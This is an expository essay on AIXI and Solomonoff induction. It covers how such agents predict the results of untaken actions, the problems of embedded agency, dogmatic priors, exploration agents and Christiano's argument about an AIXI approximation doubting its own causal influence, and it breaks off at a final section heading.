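# What would have happened otherwise: AIXI's predictions about untaken actions and counterfactuals for embedded agents

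## Predicting a sequence and predicting the effects of an action

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines a general method for predicting data, which Ray Solomonoff developed around 1960, with a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as a theoretical standard and as an idealized case for studying what a rational agent has to assume.

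One of those assumptions concerns action counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. AIXI needs almost no extra machinery to make such claims, because its model of the world treats actions as inputs from outside. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, so its actions come from inside that world. Theorists of universal artificial intelligence (the field that grew up around AIXI), decision theory and agent foundations have tried to work out what such an agent could use instead.

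Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella or sunglasses needs only one weather forecast, because the choice doesn't affect the weather. When a doctor must either irradiate a tumour or cut it out, the patient's future depends on the treatment, so the doctor needs a prediction for each option and can check only the one for the treatment chosen. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls settings of the first kind passive and settings of the second kind reactive, and describes the analysis of reactive ones as "immensely more involved".

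The person with the umbrella only has to predict what they will see, while the doctor also has to predict what they would see if they chose the other treatment. If the patient has surgery and recovers, nobody observes what radiation would have done to that patient on that day. The doctor can look at other patients, but then needs some theory of why those patients are similar in the relevant ways.

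### Solomonoff prediction

Solomonoff's method answers the first question. The data form a string of bits, and the hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight, as in Occam's razor. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. To predict the next bit, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

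An equivalent description, up to a constant factor, uses hypotheses that are themselves probabilistic. Each hypothesis ν_i assigns probabilities to strings and has a starting weight w_i, and the universal distribution is the weighted sum

ξ_U(x) = Σ_i w_i ν_i(x).

The mixture learns by Bayes' rule. After the data x, the weight of a hypothesis becomes w_i ν_i(x) / ξ_U(x), so hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight relative to those that did not. For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, "always 0" and "a fair coin", and "always 0" starts with twice the weight. The coin hypothesis gives four zeros a probability of 1/16, so after four zeros the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of "always 0", and the mixture gives the next zero a probability of 65/66.

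The full list of hypotheses includes semimeasures that are not proper probability measures. A probability measure gives a string exactly as much probability as its two one-bit continuations have together. A semimeasure can give the string more, so it need only satisfy ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1). This allows for programs that stall. For example, a program that prints a single 0 and then loops forever adds weight to the string 0 but to neither 00 nor 01. The hypotheses are also lower semicomputable, which means that some program can produce a rising series of underestimates that approaches the true probability, though nobody can tell at any point how close it has come. The universal distribution belongs to this same class, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that it is neither computable nor a proper probability measure.

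The method is attractive because it has a convergence guarantee. Suppose the data are one infinite sequence α that some program prints, and that the matching hypothesis starts with weight w. The error at each step is 1 − p, where p is the probability the mixture gave to the symbol that actually comes. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a short proof that these errors, summed over all time, never exceed ln(1/w). The true hypothesis gives every initial stretch of α probability 1, so the mixture gives it at least w. That probability is also the product of the mixture's one-step predictions p, so the sum of −ln p is at most ln(1/w). Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the same bound holds for the summed error. For a weight of 2^−100, the bound is 100 ln 2, or about 69.

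A similar result holds for random sources, where ln(1/w) bounds the expected sum of squared distances between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that a predictor can predict this well without ever identifying the true hypothesis, because it only has to get the next symbols right.

That is a strength in forecasting, but it causes trouble with counterfactuals because the guarantee covers only the sequence that occurs. Suppose a source prints only zeros, and a predictor has seen a million of them. It rightly gives the next zero a probability close to 1. But suppose we want its prediction after a million zeros followed by a one. The true hypothesis gives that string probability zero, so it drops out of the calculation and only false hypotheses remain. Under some of them the zeros resume,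 and under others the ones continue. The remaining deterministic hypotheses all agree about every symbol so far, so the data can't distinguish between them, and only their starting weights favor one over another. This hardly matters for a pure forecaster, since the string never occurs, but an agent has to predict the results of an action it never takes whenever it considers an option and rejects it.

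The guarantee also requires the weight w to be above zero, so the process that generates the data has to be among the hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, follow game theorists in calling this a grain of truth.

Without it, even simple patterns can cause problems. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits may be anything at all. For some of these sequences, all of them uncomputable, the universal distribution's probability for the correct even bit fails to converge to 1, because the distribution, a semimeasure, keeps assigning some probability to the possibility that no further symbol comes. Rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to one restores convergence, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov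 (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that it can be so slow that the summed error on the copied bits is still infinite.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also discuss sequences that alternate between inputs and labels, where a computable rule fixes each label. If the predictor takes the inputs as given, instead of treating them as more symbols in the sequence, its total error on the labels stays below a constant. An agent's record similarly alternates between its own choices and what it sees, so it matters a good deal whether the choices count as inputs or as data.

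### Actions, percepts and policies

In the standard set-up, at each step t the agent outputs an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is the record of all earlier actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or its probabilities, for every history.

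The environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept. It assigns no probabilities to actions. To get the probability of a whole history, one multiplies the policy's probability for the first action by the environment's probability for the percept that follows, and so on for each later step.

On-policy histories are those the agent's policy can produce. Off-policy histories contain at least one action the agent would not have chosen. The limit on Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to agents through this distinction. Leike shows that if the true environment is among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value (the future reward to expect from it, with later rewards discounted) converges to the true value with probability 1. The theorem does not guarantee convergence for other policies.

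Two slot machines show why. The left one pays 0.5 on average and the right one 0.9, but the agent starts out confident that the right one pays 0.2 and gives only a tiny weight to anything better. It therefore keeps pulling the left lever. Its estimate for the left machine settles at the correct value of 0.5, but its estimate for the right machine never changes because it never observes what that machine pays. *Exploration Potential* (2016) similarly points out that an agent can predict its own rewards well without ever learning the value of the best available policy.

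Exploration partly solves this problem. If the agent tries every action often enough, then every action is on-policy and the convergence results apply to all of them. This works for slot machines, but less well in environments with traps, where some actions allow no return and an agent can try them at most once. Exploration also provides evidence only about other occasions. If the agent pulled the left lever at noon today, it still needs a model to estimate what the right lever would have paid then.

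### Conditioning and intervening

So the agent needs a model that gives answers about untaken actions, and not every kind of model does. Suppose the agent has a joint distribution, a single distribution over whole histories that gives probabilities to its own actions as well as to percepts. The natural way to ask such a model about an action is to condition on it:

P(e | a) = P(a and e) / P(a).

In words, this is the share of the cases in which the agent does a where e follows. If P(a) = 0, there are no such cases, and the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that knows its own behaviour has this problem with every action it knows it will not take, and an agent that reasons by proofs about its own choice can fare even worse. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision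 Theory*, avoid the problem by stipulating that the model gives every action some positive probability.

That makes the fraction meaningful, but it may still answer the wrong question. Everitt and colleagues mention a person who looks at cat pictures online, which is a means of procrastination and may also be evidence of bad air in the room. To put invented numbers on it, let the air be bad on half of all days, and let the person open the pictures on 80% of bad-air days and 20% of the others. Then:

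- Conditioning: P(bad air | pictures) = 0.8.
- Intervening: P(bad air | do(pictures)) = 0.5.

Conditioning uses the action as evidence about what caused it. Intervening sets the action by hand and leaves beliefs about its causes unchanged, because the action doesn't affect them. Opening a web page, for example, doesn't change the air. If s stands for the hidden facts, conditioning averages P(e | s, a) over P(s | a), while intervening averages it over P(s).

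Intervening also has the advantage of never dividing by P(a), so it can give an answer even for an action of probability zero, provided the model specifies what would follow that action in each hidden state. But Everitt and colleagues note that the operation exists only for distributions that come with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. A table of probabilities for histories does not contain one. Somebody has to supply the arrows, or the agent has to learn them, and the arrows already amount to claims about what would happen under actions nobody took.

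An agent cannot safely ignore the difference. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines sequence models that choose actions by predicting their own next action from the past. When a hidden factor influences both actions and observations, such a model can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task, an error the paper calls a delusion. The paper proposes treating actions as interventions once the model has produced them. Conditioning on actions does no harm when there is no such hidden factor.

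Still, an agent may sometimes be right to learn from its own choices. Meulemans and colleagues argue that when other agents run similar programs, an agent's own choice is evidence about theirs, and that a good reasoner should use it. Decision theorists have disagreed about this for decades.

### Alexei and Emmy

These technical options reflect two pictures of what an agent is, and Demski and Garrabrant illustrate each with a character. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how any given game would respond to any given presses. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Alexei is a Cartesian, or dualistic, agent, meaning one that is outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels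 for actions and percepts. AIXI is also Cartesian, since its formula treats actions as an input to each candidate environment.

The picture is accurate in some cases, though not for robots or people. Leike observes that it fits a program that plays chess or Go, which is presumably why so much AI research takes it for granted.

Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which agents like her differ from Alexei. They have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. The second difference threatens the grain of truth assumption, since Emmy cannot hold an exact model of a world bigger than she is. The first and third undermine action counterfactuals. Emmy's decision is "just another fact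 about the environment", which she might predict as she predicts the weather, and she makes only one decision.

Alexei can therefore predict what would happen if he pressed a button he never presses, by running the game in his head with that button as the input and reading off the screen. Emmy has no such function from actions to outcomes. A complete and correct description of her world would include what she does and what results, but it could omit what would have happened if she had acted differently. She still has to consider the alternatives in order to choose, which raises the question of what determines the answer for an action she never takes.

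## AIXI: actions as inputs to the environment

AIXI is in Alexei's position, and its hypotheses are, roughly, all the games that a computer could run. It therefore has a prediction for every button, including those it will never press, though these predictions may not be right.

### Environments as functions

Let a_1…a_t be the agent's first t actions and e_1…e_t the percepts that follow them. An environment ν is a function that returns a number

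ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t),

which is the probability that the percepts come out as e_1…e_t if the actions are a_1…a_t. The double bar separates outputs from inputs. Nothing to the right of it has a probability, because the agent simply supplies it. The number is a product of one-step probabilities, one for each percept given the history so far and the latest action.

Such a function is a chronological semimeasure if it meets two conditions. It is chronological if percepts never depend on later actions. A vending machine, for instance, can respond to the buttons a customer has pressed but not to the one they will press next. The semimeasure condition is

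ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) ≥ Σ ν(e_1…e_t e_{t+1} || a_1…a_t a_{t+1}),

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e_{t+1}. The inequality has to hold for each next action a_{t+1} separately. As with Solomonoff's semimeasures, the two sides can differ because a program may stop producing output.

The sum doesn't run over actions, so the probabilities of all the action-reward pairs can add up to more than 1, which is impossible in a distribution over pairs. For example, if an environment always returns a reward equal to the action, which is 0 or 1, then ν(0 || 0) = 1 and ν(1 || 1) = 1, and the total is 2. Leike and Hutter therefore warn that an environment "is not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts". Hutter's name for these functions, chronological conditional semimeasures, makes this mistake easy to make, so *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* replaces "conditional"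 with "contextual".

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that any policy, even one that picks every action with equal probability, turns an environment into a distribution over whole histories. The environment's one-step predictions are the same whichever policy one adds, so they contain no information about what the agent will do.

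### The mixture and the choice of action

AIXI's belief is the universal environment mixture, a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures ν_i:

ξ^AI(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = Σ_i w_i ν_i(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t).

Every weight w_i is positive, and the weights sum to at most 1. The usual choice is 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν_i. The mixture can also be defined, up to a constant factor, using programs on a universal computer with an extra input tape that holds the actions. This definition adds 2^−ℓ for every program of length ℓ that prints e_1…e_t when it reads a_1…a_t. The computer must print each percept before it reads the next action.

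Suppose the agent cares about rewards up to some final step m. AIXI's next action is then

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) ξ^AI(e_1…e_m || a_1…a_m).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term is the mixture's probability for the entire run of percepts, including the past ones, which are the same for every option. The bracket contains the total reward from now until step m. The innermost sum averages that total over the possible last percepts, and the maximum beside it selects the best last action given everything that came before. The calculation repeats these two operations for each earlier step until it reaches the present, where argmax returns the action itself instead of its value. An exact expected reward would also be divided by the probability of the past percepts, but this would scale every option equally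 and leave the choice unchanged. For an agent with no final step, Hutter discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite.

Because actions and percepts alternate, later actions can depend on what the agent has seen. Suppose ten pulls remain on two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1/2 every time. The right lever gives either 1 every time (weight 0.1) or 0 every time (weight 0.9). If the agent had to fix all ten pulls in advance, it would do best to pull left throughout, for a total of 5. One pull on the right followed by nine on the left would average 4.6, and ten on the right would average 1.

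But AIXI doesn't have to fix them in advance. It can pull the right lever once and keep going if it gets a reward, for a total of 10, or return to the left lever if it doesn't, for a total of 4.5. The average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, so AIXI tries the right lever. With nine pulls left the two plans tie, and with fewer it stays on the left. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's exploration as implicit in this sense, because AIXI has no separate rule for exploring and gathers information when the gain in later reward should make up for the reward it gives up.

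### Why every untaken action gets a prediction

To compare the levers, AIXI needs a prediction for both, though it will pull only one. Write h for the history before step t. The prediction is

ξ^AI(e_t | h a_t) = ξ^AI(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) / ξ^AI(e_1…e_{t−1} || a_1…a_{t−1}).

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses the same ratio to define how an agent learns from what it has seen. The denominator is the probability of the past percepts given the past actions. It doesn't involve the action under consideration or the probability of any action, so an action that the agent is certain to reject doesn't cause division by zero. The past percepts can't cause it either, because for any finite sequence of percepts, some program with positive weight prints that sequence whatever the agent does.

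The weights of the hypotheses also ignore how likely the actions were. After history h, hypothesis ν_i has the weight

w_i(h) = w_i ν_i(e_1…e_{t−1} || a_1…a_{t−1}) / ξ^AI(e_1…e_{t−1} || a_1…a_{t−1}).

One could multiply the numerator and denominator by the policy's probabilities for the actions to get the probability of the whole history, but this factor would cancel. A hypothesis therefore gains or loses weight only through its predictions of percepts. Past actions determine which predictions the agent can check, much as the choice of drug determines what researchers can learn from a clinical trial, but the agent's choice of those actions is not itself evidence for or against any hypothesis.

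When AIXI considers an action, it intervenes on the action rather than conditioning on it, so its beliefs about which environment it is in don't change. Wyeth and Hutter call ξ^AI "explicitly causal", in contrast to a single distribution over actions and percepts, where conditioning on an action can change the weights on environments.

Two worlds are enough to see how this works:

| | Starting weight | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
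|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| World 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has chosen 0 a million times and received a reward of 0 each time. Those rewards had probability 1 in both worlds, so the weight of world 1 is (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1), which is still 1/4. The predicted reward for choosing 1 for the first time is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4, the same as at the start.

If AIXI considered only these two worlds, it would choose 1 immediately, because it has nothing to lose by trying. The million zeros would have to come from another policy or from someone who had taken control of AIXI's actions, but AIXI's predictions cover those histories too. A forecaster that had learned to expect another 0 from the agent would have to divide by a probability close to zero to condition on a 1.

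Still, the 1/4 is just the weight that world 1 had before the agent did anything, and a million observations have not improved it.

### A definite answer can be wrong

In a variant of the lever example, the agent is in a room where every step gives a reward of 1/2. It can leave through a door that locks behind it. Outside, either every step gives a reward of 1 (weight 0.1) or every step gives a reward of 0 (weight 0.9).

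Staying is worth 0.5 per step and leaving is worth 0.1, so AIXI stays. A longer horizon doesn't change this, though it did make trying the right lever worthwhile, because there the agent could always go back. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 1/2 inside the room, so staying leaves their weights at 0.1 and 0.9, and AIXI stays at every later step for the same reason.

If the reward outside is in fact 1, AIXI gives up half of the available reward and never finds out. Its estimate for staying remains accurate, but on-policy convergence doesn't apply to its estimate for leaving.

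I don't think the decision itself is wrong, given those weights. Someone who was 90% sure that a door led to permanent misery would be right to leave it shut. The problem is that the 90% may not be based on any evidence, and nothing that happens in the room will correct it.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's weights can allow perverse results even though they favor simple environments and leave none out. Their setting has finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards and policy values lie between 0 and 1.

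The theorem applies to any computable policy π, any universal environment mixture ξ and any number ε > 0. For each such choice, there is another universal environment mixture ξ′ under which the action π recommends is the only optimal one after every history that is consistent with π and at which ξ gives π a value above ε. AIXI with the weights of ξ′ will therefore follow π for as long as π's value under ξ stays above ε. The policy could be, for example, "always press the left button".

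The proof builds a more elaborate version of the room with the door. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Then set

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Because ξ′ includes ξ, it still gives every environment in the class positive weight, so it is a universal mixture. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, and their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. Departing from π yields no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ, which is more than ε by assumption.

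With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from the policy π leads to hell. It will keep following π even if π earns only 2% of the maximum reward. If π's value falls to 1% or below, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may deviate because it would give up so little reward.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the matching prior also gets only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing. They note that an agent that cares only about the next reward does learn to predict well, because threats about later rewards can't affect it.

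Solomonoff's method does not have this problem when the universal computer changes. The choice of computer determines which programs are short, and therefore which hypotheses get the most weight, but it changes the number of prediction errors on a computable sequence only by a constant. For AIXI, the harm can be permanent even when the constant is small. With ε = 0.01, the computer behind ξ′ needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the original one. Those bits would lead a forecaster to make a handful of errors, whereas AIXI's false belief about leaving π never leads to a prediction error because AIXI always follows π.

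Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes actions irrelevant. Every program on their altered computer begins with a string of m bits, and the computer flips the agent's action at each step where the string has a 1. (They assume two actions, though the method extends to more.) All the strings have equal weight, so the probabilities of the first m percepts are the same whatever the agent does. An agent that cares about only those m steps therefore regards every policy as optimal. This mixture also returns a prediction for every action.

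One could object that nobody would choose such computers, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen computer and some standard one, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

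Another result makes me doubt that a better prior would be enough. Meulemans and colleagues recall a conjecture that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted it, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states his theorem for every choice of positive prior weights. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step, while exploring requires a long walk out and back with no reward, and the walk gets longer over time. A Bayesian agent eventually stops exploring. A second environment can be identical up to that point but give a reward of 1 per step to an agent that explores afterwards. The Bayesian agent can't detect the difference because it no longer explores, and from then on its value is 1/2 below the best possible. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

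### Exploring on purpose

These agents lack data, and there is good evidence that AIXI would use the data well if it had them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) considers an agent that must learn from a history that another policy produced. A 2002 theorem of Hutter's shows that if some policy can learn to act optimally from that history, whichever environment in the class is the true one, then AIXI can too.

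The paper's own agent, AIQI, has no such guarantee. It predicts future reward directly, without a model of how percepts follow from actions, so it can pick the action that would be best if the old policy made all the later choices. AIXI models the environment separately from the policy acting in it, so it can evaluate a policy that nobody has followed.

The simplest way to make the agent explore is to have it occasionally take a random action, say with probability 1/t at step t. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain that this can fail in general because some features of an environment may appear so rarely that the random actions keep missing them. Researchers have therefore designed agents that explore more deliberately.

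BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, calculates how much it expects to learn from the most informative policy available. If that amount is above a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, the agent follows that policy for a while. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. Under a condition on how fast the agent's planning horizon grows, the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, goes to zero.

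An agent using Thompson sampling instead draws one environment at random using its current weights, acts as if it were the true one for long enough to cover most of its discounted future, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in the class. A false belief that some untried policy is terrible can't keep the agent from ever trying it, because the agent will sooner or later draw an environment in which that policy is best.

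The two methods don't supply the same counterfactuals. Leike and colleagues point out that BayesExp explores thoroughly enough to learn what would happen under policies it doesn't follow. Thompson sampling tries only policies that are optimal in some environment it might draw, so in some classes of environments its predictions about other policies go untested.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives an even stronger guarantee for an agent called Inq. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment.

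Exploration sacrifices reward even when every mistake is reversible. Leike and colleagues describe slot machines in which the first arm always pays slightly less than 1, exactly one of the n other arms pays 1, and the rest pay 0. A Bayesian agent keeps taking the first arm and loses a little on each pull. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other arms before it finds the best one. With 1,000 other arms and a first arm that pays 0.99, the Bayesian agent loses about 10 over 1,000 pulls, and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

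Exploration does much more harm when there are traps. In the room with the door, a Thompson sampling agent has a 10% chance on each draw of sampling the world where the outside is good, and its weights don't change while it stays in. It has a 90% chance of having left after 22 draws and is certain to leave eventually. By its own weights, it then gets 1 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9, an average of 0.1 compared with 0.5 for AIXI. BayesExp also leaves once its threshold drops below the 0.47 bits it expects to learn by going through the door.

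Oddly, this doesn't count against either agent under the usual definition of success, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once the door has locked the agent in a world that gives no reward, every policy earns 0, so the agent is doing as well as possible. Leike and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that such an agent has to explore all the traps in case one contains something valuable.

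Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. They assume that no course of action in the true environment keeps reward close to the maximum forever. Under that assumption, if an agent has the kind of guarantee Inq has, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring the event about with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to, which would be a serious handicap for a capable agent in the real world. This is because, for each thing the agent hasn't recently tried, some computable environment offers a great reward for trying it, and an agent with this guarantee has to be ready for all of these environments.

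Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. When it expects to learn enough, it lets the mentor choose the actions, and it does so less and less often as time goes on. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor. That is a weaker promise than optimality, and if the mentor never opens the door, Mentee may never learn what is behind it. But I find it hard to see how an agent could get reliable data about irreversible actions without either taking the risk itself or relying on someone who already knows something. (Agents that can predict their own choices have further trouble with exploration.)

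### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

All of these guarantees depend on a grain of truth, meaning that the true environment must be in AIXI's class. The class is so large that this is a mild assumption for many purposes, but it does not include AIXI itself.

The class of lower semicomputable environments doesn't include an environment that runs a copy of AIXI and shows the copy's actions to the agent as percepts. If it did, some program could produce rising underestimates that converge to the environment's probabilities. AIXI's choice is definite once we fix a rule for ties, so one percept has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. We could then compute the copy's next action by running the program until one of the underestimates passed 1/2, but AIXI is not computable.

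AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers possible, because it has to choose between actions. Suppose the best estimates so far put the value of one action at 0.50 and another at 0.49, and both estimates may still change. However long we wait, we might not be able to tell whether the second will overtake the first or whether the two are exactly equal. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite future, is not even limit computable. This means that no program can output a series of guesses at its actions that eventually settles on the right ones.

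They also found a limit-computable version that uses a different definition of value and accepts any action within a small margin of the best. Even this version is not computable for at least some choices of universal computer, so it is outside the class by the same argument.

This doesn't matter for problems like Alexei's, where the mixture ξ^AI never has to predict AIXI's actions, but it does when the environment contains something that works like AIXI. If two AIXIs play a repeated game, each is part of the other's environment, and neither has the other among its hypotheses.

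## AIXI on a physical computer: two models that differ only about untaken actions

Nobody can build AIXI itself, but an approximation could run on a computer. The computer would be part of the world, so a good enough simulation of the world would also compute the agent's actions. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such an agent would probably come to doubt that its actions have any effect, and would then behave erratically.

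### Two models of one wire

Christiano puts the agent, A, in an indestructible box. An input wire, W1, brings in its percepts and an output wire, W2, carries its actions out. The universe follows simple laws that A can infer, and A's own computer obeys them too. Two of A's hypotheses are:

- **Model 1:** A's outputs set the voltage on W2. Everything else, including the computer in the box, follows physical law, and A receives what arrives on W1.
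- **Model 2:** A's outputs have no effect. Everything, including W2, follows physical law, and A receives what arrives on W1.

Suppose W2 switches a lamp that A can see. A outputs 1 and the lamp lights. Under Model 1, it lights because A's output went onto the wire. Under Model 2, it lights because the transistors in the computer put a 1 on the wire, as the laws of physics required. The models differ only about what would have happened if A had output 0. Under Model 1 the lamp would have stayed dark, and under Model 2 it would have lit anyway.

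The wire is intact in both models. One commenter took Model 2 to mean that it is cut, and objected that A would soon notice. If A outputs 0 at the next step as a test, the simulated computer in Model 2 runs the same test and also outputs 0, so both models predict a dark lamp. Exploration helped the agent with the two levers because the other lever produced new data, but it doesn't help here because anything A tries becomes part of the actual sequence, where the models agree.

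They do differ in length. Model 2 has to locate W1 in the universe but can leave W2 alone. Model 1 also has to specify where W2 is, and when and how to override its voltage. Christiano puts the extra cost at 10,000 bits and suspects that this is too low. (A commenter pointed out that W2 should be easier to find once a program has found W1. Christiano agreed, but thought the remaining cost was large enough for his argument.)

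Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, and both models have given every percept so far a probability of 1. After any history h, the ratio of their weights is therefore still

w_2(h) / w_1(h) = (w_2 × 1) / (w_1 × 1) = 2^10,000,

which is a number with 3,011 digits.

### Why Model 2 drops out and Model 3 might not

This overwhelming weight has no direct effect on what A does. Let V_1(a) be the expected reward for action a under Model 1. Under Model 2 the expected reward is some constant c, whatever A does. If these were the only hypotheses, the difference in value between actions a and b would be

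[w_1 V_1(a) + w_2 c] − [w_1 V_1(b) + w_2 c] = w_1 [V_1(a) − V_1(b)].

The constant cancels, so A picks the action that is best under Model 1 even though it is almost certain that Model 1 is false. An exact agent responds to even the smallest difference. A real program might not, because the smallest positive number in double-precision arithmetic is 2^−1,074, and a naive calculation would round the difference to zero. Programmers could avoid this by leaving out every hypothesis that ignores the actions. A commenter suggested something similar, arguing that only the remaining hypotheses affect the choice.

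Christiano replied that some hypotheses are only slightly longer than Model 2 and do respond to actions. Model 3, an example he calls intentionally silly, ignores A's outputs unless A sends the string 0011011000111010100, in which case A's next input includes a large reward.

Suppose this rule adds 500 bits to Model 2. Model 3 then outweighs Model 1 by a factor of 2^9,500, and with bounded rewards and any ordinary horizon, nothing Model 1 predicts can offset that. If no other hypotheses interfered, A would send the string. When no special reward arrived, Model 3 would be ruled out and A would move on to Model 4, with a different string. The models with 100-bit strings are all far simpler than Model 1, and sending every such string would take more than 2^100 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

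Christiano expects A to behave arbitrarily rather than work through the strings in this way, because many other odd models would also influence it.

A can at least refute Model 3 by sending the string. A would never test a model in which sending the string brought zero reward forever, like the threat in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

### Could limited computation save the agent?

Christiano begins by pretending that A can do perfect induction, but the argument can't apply literally to exact AIXI, because none of AIXI's hypotheses can compute its actions. The argument is about approximations of AIXI, whose actions a simulation can compute. The exact mixture would favor Model 2 given such an agent's history, but the agent's own beliefs might not be close to the exact mixture.

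Christiano gives a reason why they might not. A can't run a complete simulation of a universe that contains A, so it can check only a few of the values that Model 2 predicts for W2. Checking Model 1 is easy, because A only has to compare its output with the wire. If A treats every unchecked value as a coin flip, Model 2 loses a factor of 2 each time and has lost its advantage after 10,000 unchecked values. A would then act sensibly because it couldn't work out what its own program would do.

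Christiano thinks it is fragile to count on an AI failing to realize something, and he gives several reasons to expect that A would realize it. A sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability, say 1%, to the claim that Model 2 gets all the unchecked values right, rather than treating each value as a separate coin flip. That reduces Model 2's 10,000-bit advantage by about 7 bits in total. An agent that couldn't reason this way would presumably also struggle to predict the weather, or anything else too complicated to simulate.

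The same answer applies to a commenter's argument that A could never hold Model 2, because simulating it would mean simulating A simulating it, and so on forever. Christiano replied to a similar objection by saying that he can't model himself either, yet he can still learn a model in which human behavior follows from physics.

A might also be able to observe its own hardware, such as the transistor that drives W2. Any model that predicts A's observations would then need the physics of that transistor, which already gives the value on W2. Model 1's override is right only when Model 2 is also right, so A gains almost nothing by believing the override. Finally, A's inference software might save computation by using the fact that an algorithm produces A's outputs. A would then give some probability to the two models being equivalent, and the evidence would eventually lead A to favor Model 2.

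These reasons are fairly convincing if physics fixes A's outputs. But suppose A makes some choices with a truly random device and sees only the results. Model 2 can give each result a probability of only 1/2, while Model 1 reads it from the input. The two models are level after 10,000 such choices, and then Model 1 pulls ahead. Model 3 falls behind along with Model 2. Even without a random device, if Model 2 gave each correct output a probability of 99%, it would lose its advantage after about 690,000 steps. Christiano expects the same problems in more realistic settings where A can't predict the world perfectly, but that is also where A could get evidence for Model 1. (If A could see the random device before it acted, this evidence would disappear, for the same reason as with the transistor.)

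### Are the actions free?

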